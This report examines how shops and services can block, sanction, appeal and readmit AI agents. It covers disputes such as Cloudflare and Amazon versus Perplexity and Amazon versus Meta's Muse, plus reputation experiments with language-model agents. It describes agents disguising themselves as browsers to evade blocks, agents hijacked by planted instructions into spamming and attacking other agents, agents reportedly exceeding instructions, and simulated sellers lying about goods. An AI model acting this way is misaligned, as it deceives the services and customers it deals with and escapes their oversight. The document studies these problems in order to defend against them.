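Confirmation is the cheapest option here because it greatly reduces the cost of a wrong flag. That changes if each harmful agent can still cause more than about €500 of damage despite confirmation. An agent that can read customers' addresses may well exceed that limit, since a phone call to confirm an order doesn't protect the addresses.

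The review can then determine which agents face the more serious sanction. If it confirms all the harmful agents and clears nine in ten of the harmless ones, the marketplace blocks 95 harmful agents and about 20 harmless ones. More than four in five blocks are now correct, although the detector is no better than before.

If graduated sanctions depend only on the number of offences, a thief who knows that the first brings a warning can steal once and leave. The severity of the response should therefore depend on the harm and its likely cause. An assistant that misreads quantities can have a cure period, with a limit of one machine per order until its operator fixes the fault. If someone has hijacked the assistant, the shop should suspend it even though the operator did nothing dishonest. Deliberate theft by the operator doesn't call for a cure period.

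A suspension, like a revoked credential in the Chinese system, takes effect only at the next check. The term *accountability surface*, as used by He and colleagues, means the set of actions that leave a verified record of which agent performed them. A service might verify the agent once per session, at every call, or at every message. If the shop checks only when a session begins, a suspended assistant can carry on until the session ends. More frequent checks shorten this delay, but they also let the shop link more of what an agent does over time.

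### How wide to block

What a shop blocks should depend on what caused the fault, as should its choice of where to attach a record. If one copy of an agent has a false memory, the shop should block that copy. If an update introduced the fault, it should block the new version. If the operator has been removing the confirmation step to increase sales, the shop has to block the operator, because the operator could do the same in its next version.

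To block one copy of an agent and not the others, a shop needs an ID that stays the same after a restart. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that when a user reloads a saved session, the company running the system should keep the original ID. They also suggest linking an agent's ID to those of any agents it creates, so that an investigator who finds one can trace the rest. A user could evade both measures by copying the old inputs into a new session by hand. If the company offers no such IDs, the shop may have to choose between blocking every copy and blocking none.

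Blocking a whole model provider is rarely proportionate, but it might make sense for a few hours if an attack works against every product built on the provider's model.

Some recent blocks cover a whole class of agents without accusing any one of them of harm. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* reports that Delta and Yelp have shut AI agents out, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents as well as Meta's. These blocks are closer to admission rules than to sanctions, and an agent can't get them lifted by behaving better, so an operator needs to know which kind of block it faces.

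### Whom to tell

When one shop blocks an agent, the agent can still operate elsewhere. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes recommendations to its user across many services. The agent malfunctions, by chance or because of planted instructions, and floods discussion forums with spam, overloads services, and attacks other agents by planting instructions for them. One service can revoke the agent's access key and perhaps block its internet address. But the key identifies the agent only at that service, so other services get no warning and the agent can carry on there.

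Chan and colleagues propose giving every service the same ID for an agent, which shows who runs it. Services block the agent and report it to the company running it. After several reports about the same ID, the company investigates and can shut the agent down for everyone. Telling only the user might not work, because she may be running many agents in the background without watching any of them. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the company may ignore the reports too, and that it's unclear how much damage such disruption would do.

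The shop should usually tell the customer as well, since someone may be misusing her account. If the shop suspects the operator of theft, it may want to secure the evidence before sending the operator a detailed report.

Warning other shops about an agent has larger benefits and larger risks than just blocking it. Suppose an agent visits 50 shops, and each needs three bad orders before it notices the problem. The agent can place 150 bad orders if the shops all act alone, but only three if the first shop warns the others and they believe it. But if the first shop is wrong, a harmless assistant loses access to 50 shops, and its operator has to persuade all of them to let it back.

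### What email blocklists got right and wrong

Mail servers have shared blocklists for decades, so researchers can measure how well the lists work. Jung and Sit (2004), in *An Empirical Study of Spam Traffic and the Use of DNS Black Lists*, examined mail arriving at an MIT laboratory. Of the spam sources they identified, 80% were on at least one of seven popular lists. Some of the lists agreed closely, so a sender's appearance on two of them may be little better evidence than its appearance on one.

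Individual blocklists can miss more. In *Filtering Spam with Behavioral Blacklisting*, Ramachandran, Feamster and Vempala (2007) found that up to 35% of the spam reaching their traps came from addresses that neither Spamhaus nor SpamCop, two leading blocklists, had listed at the time.

False alarms are harder to measure because a researcher has to know which messages the recipients wanted. *Shades of Grey* (Sinha, Bailey and Jahanian, 2008) compared several blocklists with the mail on one university network and found appreciable numbers of both false alarms and misses.

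A correct listing can also affect people who did nothing wrong. *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues, 2020) examined 151 public blocklists of internet addresses, not all of them for email. More than half contained addresses that several people shared or that passed from one person to another. The study estimated that a listing could affect up to 78 legitimate users, for up to 44 days.

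Agents that run on rented cloud servers have the same problem if shops list their addresses. A list of operators avoids this but does more damage when an entry is wrong or out of date. The list should therefore record what happened, who reported it and when each entry expires, so that shops can decide whether the reason applies to them. For example, a shop that sells only books may not care that an agent once mishandled a bank transfer.

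Companies can also use a shared blocklist against competitors. A retailer with its own shopping assistant gains if other retailers refuse a rival's. Requiring evidence for each entry makes this harder, but the retailer can still report every fault in a rival's agent and ignore faults in its partners' agents. A sensible rule would be to have someone without a competing product review each entry before it takes effect at other companies.

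### Perplexity and Cloudflare

In August 2025, Cloudflare removed Perplexity, an AI search company, from its list of verified bots. Its post *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* describes a test prompted by customers' complaints. Cloudflare set up new websites with instructions that banned all bots, then asked Perplexity's search engine about them, and it returned details of their contents. Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, further requests came from a program that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac and used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range. In a similar test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped crawling when the site's instructions disallowed it.

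Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. It also argued that its assistant shouldn't be treated as a crawler, because it fetches a page only when a user asks about it. With this second argument, Perplexity was mainly disputing that the ban applied, rather than that it had read the pages.

Cloudflare says it removed Perplexity's agent from the list because the agent came back without identifying itself after individual sites had blocked it. Cloudflare also added rules to block the undeclared traffic. Its evidence doesn't show whether removal from the list changed Perplexity's behaviour.

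### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity concerns Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop in a customer's account. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says it and Perplexity agreed to pause agentic shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later brought the feature back disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon sued in November 2025. Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026) adds Amazon's claims that the agent didn't stop after several formal demands and that it sent private account information to Perplexity's servers.

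Perplexity argued in *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025) that an assistant working for a customer has the same permissions as the customer. On that view, Amazon has no more right to exclude the assistant than to choose the customer's browser.

In March 2026, a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its Comet agent out of Amazon's password-protected accounts, but the order never took effect because higher courts suspended it during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The customer's own browser contacts Amazon. Comet sends images of the screen to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to click, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court concluded that, under the anti-hacking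 law, the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It limited this conclusion to the evidence before it.

The ruling left Amazon free to block agents by technical means and to sue over its terms of use. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court let the decision stand on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Eslinger's *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that on 1 December the trial judge dismissed parts of the complaint but allowed claims about Perplexity's assistant for iPhones and iPads to proceed.

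According to Amazon, the agent stopped at first and then came back in disguise, though no court has yet made a final decision on that. Shops can't count on a quick court order. Thirteen months after Amazon sued, it had no injunction in force and the case was still at an early stage.

### Amazon and Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal assistant that can shop and book appointments, on 8 September 2026. Amazon asked to be removed from the service, Meta declined, and Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a pop-up warning that an unauthorised AI agent was breaking terms they had agreed to.

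Constantin reports Amazon's complaints that Meta never told it Muse would use the store, that Muse doesn't identify itself, and that it appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods, because it uses them from secure storage. Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall* adds that, according to Meta, Muse asks for confirmation before sensitive actions, and a second agent has to approve anything it sends online. These safeguards may protect customers, but they don't address the complaint that Amazon can't tell when Muse is in a customer's account.

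Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep Muse out. It earns $68.6 billion a year from advertising, nearly a tenth of its revenue, and an agent may skip the adverts, according to UA.News' *Amazon and Meta discuss Muse AI agent's access to online store*. Amazon also runs its own shopping agents. Its spokesperson said that companies offering to buy from other businesses should respect those businesses' choices. The spokesperson added that delivery apps and travel agencies routinely ask businesses to opt in, according to The Business Times' *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site* (2026). Yet Amazon's own agent for buying from other sites lets brands opt out rather than asking them to opt in, according to Digital Trends. Meta's position is weaker still, because it refused when Amazon tried to opt out.

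Muse didn't leave voluntarily, and there is no public account of it identifying itself to Amazon or disguising itself to get past the block. *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* (Herrera, 2026) reported that in late November the two companies were discussing an end to the block. They hadn't reached an agreement, and search results and advertising were among the main sticking points. This suggests that better security alone won't get Muse back in.

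### Banks and outside agents

In October 2026, several large US banks announced or disclosed limits on agents that customers use to access their accounts. National Law Review gives details for four of the banks.

| Bank | Restriction | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Outside agents may not log in with a customer's credentials | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
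| Citigroup | Outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited read-only data through approved services |
| Charles Schwab | Blocks unauthorised agents, including Muse | Schwab is developing connections that give information but can't move money |
| Wells Fargo | No general block, but the bank may end an agent's access at any time | Customers may use agents at their own risk |

Bank of America was also restricting access, and Morgan Stanley began blocking outside agents, although a spokesperson said the bank hadn't observed any rogue ones. Gulf News found no confirmed reports of customers losing money. The reports of agents going beyond their instructions and phoning bank call centres came from unnamed sources. So the banks acted mostly on a risk, which is easier to justify when a mistaken transfer may be impossible to reverse.

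Banks also have a financial motive to block agents. Money in an ordinary checking account earns about 0.1%, and an agent could automatically move it somewhere that pays 3.3% to 5%. National Law Review cites an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year. Danny Lohrfink of Wealth.com says in The Daily Upside's *Why Some Banks Are Blocking AI Access* that the effort of moving money keeps it where banks can lend it out. A block on all transfers, which protects customers from faulty agents, also keeps banks from losing these deposits when an agent works properly.

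Some agents kept trying. Schwab's chief executive said in October that the company was blocking attempts every week, in the "tens and twenties", according to IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. That number is small, but it includes only the agents Schwab detects. An agent that uses a customer's password can look just like the customer to the bank, so nobody outside can tell how many get through. None of the banks has reported an agent changing its behaviour to regain access.

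Some banks have also shifted losses from undetected agents onto customers. From January 2027, JPMorgan's terms treat whatever an agent does as authorised by the customer who gave it access, and Wells Fargo's already do. A customer may therefore bear the loss from an agent that JPMorgan meant to block but failed to recognise. This gives customers a strong reason not to share their passwords, but gives the agent's operator hardly any reason to be careful unless customers can recover the money from the operator.

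### Appeals

An operator can appeal a block only if it knows about it. Cloudflare's test and Amazon's pop-up both became public, but many blocked agents get only an error page. The shop should tell the operator which rule the agent broke, on which orders and when, and how long the block lasts. It may have to withhold details that would help a thief evade detection, but it can usually show an honest operator its own orders.

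Someone other than the person who imposed the block should quickly decide the appeal. A day's delay does little harm if the agent can still browse, but it could ruin a small operator that has lost its only large customer. Until the decision, the shop could let the agent place orders that the customer confirms herself. Customers also need a way to complain, because a customer may know that an unusual order, such as one for four coffee machines, was what she wanted.

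Appeals can't make up for a poor detector. In the example with 198 wrongly blocked agents, suppose a quarter of their operators appeal and all of them win, while no harmful agent gets back in. The marketplace restores about 50 agents, but only 39% of the remaining blocks are correct. Small operators may not have time to appeal, and Chan and colleagues warn that using information about users to predict fraud could unfairly deny some users service. The marketplace therefore also has to recheck some uncontested blocks.

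### Readmission

The shop's conditions for readmitting an agent should depend on why the agent was blocked. The shop can test the assistant that misread quantities by rerunning the orders that went wrong and some similar ones. After a hijacking, the shop needs to know that the operator has replaced any stolen keys and removed any planted memories. An agent blocked for hiding its identity could return once it signs its requests, if it did nothing else wrong.

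Even then, the shop can restore access gradually by putting the agent on another trial, with lower spending limits and more checks. Similarly, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that it had restored limited access to one of its own models, built for long tasks, under added monitoring. A company can inspect its own model much more closely than a shop can inspect a stranger's assistant, so the shop has more reason to rely on limits. Schwab's planned read-only connections would let in agents that it now blocks, but wouldn't allow them to make the transfers it worries about.

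Readmission terms can't be much harsher than the terms for newcomers, or the operator will abandon its name and return under a new one. In the earlier example, a ten-period trial cost an honest newcomer about 64. If readmission cost more than that plus the price of a new name, an operator with nothing else invested in the old name would do better to start again. The shop can impose harsher terms only on an operator that it would recognise under a new name, which requires some form of identity binding.

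A block also needs an end date or a review date, because after six months the blocked software may no longer exist and the company may have new owners. Automatic expiry would let a thief wait out the block, so for deliberate theft the shop could require the company to apply for readmission.

If the shop finds that it blocked the assistant by mistake, it should restore the assistant's old limits and remove the mark from its record. Requiring a new trial would punish the operator for the shop's error. The shop should also send the correction to every shop that received the original warning, because some of them will still be refusing the assistant's orders.

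## Measuring whether the system reduces harm

After a year of lists, trials and deposits, the shop will want to know whether they have reduced harm. Many of its figures, such as the number of agents blocked, could look just as good if harm hadn't fallen.

### What would count as success

The system is effective if it reduces harm per unit of agent activity, after counting the harm that moves to other services and the honest agents it shuts out. Suppose each harmful session costs the victim €360, and one in twenty honest sessions leads to an order that earns €60.

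| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sessions at the shop | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| Harmful sessions at the shop | 200 | 90 |
| Harmful sessions moved to other shops | 0 | 70 |
| Honest orders lost | 0 | 495 |

The shop's harm rate has halved, from 2 to 1 per 1,000 sessions. The shop saves €39,600 in losses and gives up €29,700 in profit, a net gain of €9,900. But the harm that moved to other shops costs them €25,200, so the shops together are €15,300 worse off. Including that harm, the rate has fallen only to about 1.8 per 1,000.

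The shops' combined loss is smaller if some refused customers buy from another shop instead, because one shop's lost sale is then another's gain.

The shop should also measure harm per order and per login rather than per session, because more harmless browsing would lower the rate per session without preventing any thefts. It should track total harm as well, because refusing half of all agents at random would halve the harm at the shop but leave the rate unchanged.

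### What counts of blocks and registrations miss

The number of blocked agents can rise or fall whether a system is improving or getting worse. In the earlier marketplace example, a detector blocked 293 agents, 198 of them harmless, and a worse detector would have blocked more. A list that deterred every thief would have nobody to block.

The number of registrations is a poor measure of harm reduction, since only 3% to 15% of the ERC-8004 identities in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* had a valid file that listed a service. Researchers have measured the share of bad senders that email blocklists contain, but that share doesn't show how much harm a list prevents, because a listed sender can move to a new address.

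A count of recorded harm can also mislead if the system changes how much harm the shop notices. Suppose the shop used to detect half of 200 harmful sessions and so recorded 100. The new system cuts the true number to 120, but its better monitoring detects 90% of them, so the shop records 108. Harm has fallen by 40%, but recorded harm has risen by 8%. The shop needs a measure that doesn't depend on its own monitoring, such as reversed payments.

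A business should also count harm across all customers, not just those it recognises as using agents. Few personal assistants seem to identify themselves, and strict rules may lead more of them to pose as ordinary browsers. Their thefts would then be counted under people instead of agents.

### Evidence from eBay and the laboratory

The evidence from online markets is better, and some of it comes from controlled experiments. In *The Value of Reputation on eBay*, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006) worked with an established dealer who sold matched pairs of vintage postcard lots, one under his usual name and the other under a new one. The seller and the quality of the goods were the same, so a consistent difference in price had to come from the record attached to each name. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the established name, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling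 price.

This premium gives a seller only a little to lose. On a €400 sale it is worth about €32, so a seller who keeps one €400 payment and sends nothing gains as much as the premium on about twelve honest sales. The threat of losing the premium should deter a seller who expects hundreds more sales, but not one who is about to leave. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that eBay sellers' negative feedback rises by 44% before they exit.

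A smaller experiment in the same study compared new sellers with and without one or two negative reports. The reports made no detectable difference to what buyers would pay. A negative report may therefore carry almost no penalty for a seller using a new name. Neither experiment shows that reputation made anyone more honest, because the dealer behaved honestly under every name.

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) measured honesty in a laboratory study, *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, in which volunteers traded for 30 rounds. In each round, a buyer decided whether to send money, and the seller then decided whether to ship. Some volunteers traded with strangers they knew nothing about, some with strangers whose past conduct they could see, and some with the same partner throughout.

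| Market | Buyers sent money | Sellers shipped |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, no feedback | 37% | 39% |
| Strangers, with feedback | 56% | 73% |
| Same partner | 83% | 87% |

Multiplying the two columns shows that about 14% of possible trades went through without feedback, 41% with it, and 72% between regular partners. Feedback helped a lot, but less than a lasting relationship did. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels explain the gap as a public goods problem, in which a buyer who takes a chance on a seller produces information that mostly benefits other buyers. Similarly, a shop that gives an unknown assistant its first trial bears the risk, while later shops get the record.

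In the laboratory, feedback was always accurate and nobody could change names. The results therefore show what reputation can do once a market has solved the hardest problems, inaccurate feedback and name changes. For AI agents, those conditions come closest to holding when the record belongs to a verified operator and the reports come from shops' own order data. They don't hold for a registry where anyone can open an account and write a review. The same volunteers also took part in every round, whereas an assistant's operator can replace its model partway through.

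Ratings in working markets also tend to drift upwards. According to research that Hu and colleagues cite, nearly all Airbnb listings have between 4.5 and 5 stars, and much of the growth in ratings reflects laxer standards rather than better service. A rising average is therefore poor evidence that harm is falling, and a fixed threshold excludes fewer agents as standards slip. The shop can check for inflation by comparing scores with reversed payments. If agents with 4.8 stars cause as many reversals as agents with 4.5 stars did two years ago, ratings have inflated.

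### Does reputation change how language models behave?

Since 2025, researchers have run versions of these experiments with language models in place of people. Many use *social dilemmas*, games in which each player gains by cheating but everyone does better if nobody cheats.

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in three scenarios: the prisoner's dilemma, a voluntary energy-saving scheme, and an investment game in which one side could break its promise to share the proceeds. The agents scored each other after each encounter, could gossip about what had happened, and chose whom to keep dealing with.

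*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a donation game in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. The same two agents never meet again, so a donor gains only if the recipient's public message leads others to be generous to the donor later. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in four games with changing partners. Each player could see what its partner had done in the last three rounds.

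| Experiment | Runs | Without reputation | With reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues: one model, three games | 5 per game | 9–19% cooperation | 85–98% |
| Zhu and colleagues: eight models, donation game with no known end | 5 per model | 0–36% cooperation | 60–100% |
| Tewolde and colleagues: six models, four games | 3 per combination | 7% of the gain from full cooperation | 23–32% |

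The last row measures payoffs, so it isn't directly comparable with the others, but the effect is clearly weaker. The form of the record may partly explain this. The agents in the donation game read verdicts in plain language. When Zhu and colleagues replaced these with a bare 0 or 1, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents what the digits meant, and even then several models did worse than with words. Tewolde and colleagues showed players a list of past moves. Adding the histories of a partner's earlier partners reduced the gain from 32% to 23%.

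Partner choice may also explain part of the difference. Ren and colleagues let agents drop partners they distrusted, and they gave some agents a cooperative disposition from the start. Removing gossip made little difference, and cooperation stayed between 81% and 96%. Removing reputations but keeping gossip cut cooperation to between 26% and 46%. In a group of 20, agents can learn a lot from their own encounters, and gossip might matter more in a market with thousands of participants.

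*CoopEval* gives reason to doubt that agents will reward good behaviour. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. They did punish cheating, by cheating 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just cheated.

As in the human laboratory, dealing repeatedly with the same partner worked better than reputation and achieved 59% of the possible gain. Binding contracts, in which players agreed on payments that depended on what each did, achieved 80%. Lei and colleagues found something similar in a simulated shop where GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers knew the true quality of their goods and could lie about it. They exploited the market when only ratings restrained them, and lied less when they could back a claim with a deposit that went to a buyer who proved it false. Both results favour putting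 money at stake, although the money was imaginary and the judge never made a mistake.

Language models may inflate ratings as people do. Ren and colleagues found that about 90% of the gossip in the energy-saving game was positive, though most of it may have been deserved, since 85% of the agents took part in the scheme. The donation game gives clearer evidence, because ordinary chat models made mainly neutral comments about agents that refused to donate, while models built for step-by-step reasoning mostly criticised them.

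### Their own scores or other agents' scores

Cooperation can rise because agents avoid partners with bad records, or because agents behave better to protect their own records. Only the second effect is deterrence, and many experiments don't separate the two.

*SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) separated them using five small open models. Each trial was a single round of the prisoner's dilemma against a stranger with a public score. In half the trials, the model was told that future opponents would see its choice on its record. In the other half, its choice was anonymous.

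| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cooperation with high-scoring partners, compared with low-scoring ones | 53 points | 37 points |
| Extra cooperation when the model's own choice goes on record | 12 points | 4 points |

The models gave much more weight to other agents' scores than to their own. However, each trial ended after one round, so a model faced no penalty for ignoring its own record.

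The donation game is a fairer test, because agents keep playing and those with a bad reputation lose later donations. In theory, cooperation can last if the agents' discount factor δ is at least *c*/*b*, where *c* is what the donor gives up and *b* is what the recipient gains. Zhu and colleagues found that most models roughly followed this logic. Six of the eight never donated without gossip, and cooperation generally increased with δ, especially among the reasoning models. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to donate even with gossip.

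Some language models can therefore respond to the prospect of a bad record, at least within one game and with the record in front of them. But they respond as a calculating trader would, so the threat fails when the agent has no future dealings to protect. Zhu et al. and Tewolde et al. also told each model to pursue its own gain. A shopping assistant told to please its customer might not respond to its score at all, and many operators won't tell it that it has one.

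*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) takes a more realistic approach. It has AI merchants revise a product listing over several rounds. Each merchant sees its own star rating and knows that sales depend on it, but its instructions don't mention that false claims lower the rating, so it has to work that out from its own results.

The evidence that models use other agents' records is more consistent. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026) tested 18 models in about 4,400 small simulated societies, where agents tended to copy the favouritism they had seen in their own group. The stronger models went by an individual's record when it conflicted with the group's behaviour. This is useful if an AI agent chooses the shop's suppliers, but it doesn't make a customer's assistant more careful.

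### New identities and changed prompts

Few of these experiments let a cheat come back under a new name. *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) does, in a simulated used-car market with twelve sellers and twelve buyers, all language models. One dishonest principal runs several seller accounts and advertises poor cars as good ones. When an account's score falls below 0.3, the principal retires it and opens another, which starts at 0.8.

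With three dishonest accounts, the principal took less than 5% of the market's revenue. With nine of the twelve accounts dishonest, it took 10% to 17%, depending on which model played the buyers. That is far below its share of the accounts, so the buyers avoided most of the fraud. They did so partly by not buying, as bids fell from about ten per round to six. Karten and colleagues ran each setting three times. They varied the number of dishonest accounts but not whether the principal could replace them, so the experiment doesn't show how much the new names helped the principal. The starting score of 0.8 was also generous, since the dishonest accounts averaged 0.4 to 0.5.

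The instructions an agent receives can matter as much as the reputation system. In a market with six dishonest accounts, Karten and colleagues told buyers to check whether the price, the description and the seller's score were consistent. This cut the dishonest accounts' share of revenue by about 30% without reducing trade much. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), AI experts sold services whose quality customers couldn't judge. Reputation had ambiguous effects on the experts' honesty, but giving them a preference for fairness or efficiency nearly eliminated dishonesty.

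A single sentence can be enough. Jung and colleagues reminded models that the best move in one round may not produce the highest total. One reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, already cooperated more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones, and the reminder widened the gap from 53 to 80 points. The same sentence did nothing useful for Llama, an ordinary chat model. (This was in 30-round games against a single opponent, with no reputation scores, although the paper's conclusion describes the sentence as a reminder about reputation.)

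An operator could undo or strengthen a reputation effect by editing a line of the prompt that the shop never sees. A result for one model with one prompt is weak evidence about the next version, so researchers would need to repeat the tests across the prompts that operators actually use.

### How large a trial has to be

There seems to be no published field study of whether a list or trial period for AI agents reduces harm. A large shop could run one by randomly assigning half of its new operators to a trial period and half to ordinary access.

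Suppose the shop hopes to reduce harmful sessions from 2 to 1 per 1,000. It wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% power), and it accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two harm rates, each group needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

sessions, where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.002 and 0.001, this is about 23,500 sessions in each group. The whole comparison then depends on roughly 47 harmful sessions in one group and 23 or 24 in the other. Smaller improvements need much larger trials. Detecting a fall from 2 to 1.5 per 1,000 takes about 110,000 sessions in each group.

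The formula assumes that sessions are independent, but one careless operator may cause harm in many of them. The usual correction multiplies the sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of sessions per operator and ρ measures how similar an operator's sessions are to each other. With 100 sessions per operator and a ρ of only 0.01, the sample nearly doubles, to about 46,800 sessions from 468 operators in each group.

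The shop should assign each operator, rather than each session, to a group, because otherwise an agent that meets a restriction can try again and land in the other group. An operator might still do this by opening a new account. If a thief in the trial group returns under a new name and steals with ordinary access, the trial period will appear to have prevented a theft that still happened. If the shop can trace the new account to the same operator, it should count the theft against the operator's original group.

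A trial that is big enough to detect the fall in harm may still be too small to detect lost sales. Halving the harm rate saves 0.001 × €360, or €0.36 per session. If 5% of sessions normally lead to an order, a trial with 23,500 sessions in each group can reliably detect a drop to about 4.45%, but not a smaller one. At €60 per order, that drop costs €0.33 per session. The trial could therefore find a clear reduction in theft but miss lost sales that cancel most of the savings. The shop should choose a sample size large enough to detect both.

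Even a perfect trial covers only agents that request access, and some serious incidents in 2026 involved agents that never requested it from the affected service.

### Introducing the system in stages

A trial inside one service can't show how much harm moved to other services. A group of services could instead introduce the system one at a time in random order, and compare those that have switched with those still waiting. Services are easier to recruit this way because they all get the system eventually. The comparison also accounts for changes that affect every service. For example, if a popular model improves in May, harm should fall both at services that have switched and at those still waiting, so comparing them in May still helps show the system's effect.

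However, the comparison assumes that when one service adopts the system, the others aren't affected. Suppose ten shops with equal traffic each start with 2 harmful sessions per 1,000. Each shop that adopts the system drives away one harmful session per 1,000, and these sessions spread evenly over the shops that haven't adopted it yet, so the system prevents no harm overall.

| Shops switched | Rate at switched shops | Rate at waiting shops | Apparent reduction | True reduction |
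|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 | 0 |

Spillover between shops can make a useless system look effective, and the apparent benefit grows with every shop that adopts it. Spillover can also hide a real benefit. If the shops using the system share warnings, or an operator fixes its assistant for every customer after one shop complains, harm also falls at the shops still waiting to adopt it. Suppose the rate of harm starts at 2 and drops to 1 at the shops using the system and to 1.5 at the others. Comparing the two groups shows a reduction of 0.5, although the reduction at the shops using the system is 1.

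The organisers can look for displacement by checking whether harm rises at waiting shops just after a competitor switches. A stronger design is to group shops that attract the same agents, for example by country, and switch whole groups at once. Most of the displaced harm then stays within the group, where the organisers can count it. They could also switch every shop in some groups and only half the shops in others, to see how total harm changes with the share of shops switched. Comparing groups takes many more participants, because a hundred shops in ten countries provide only ten groups.
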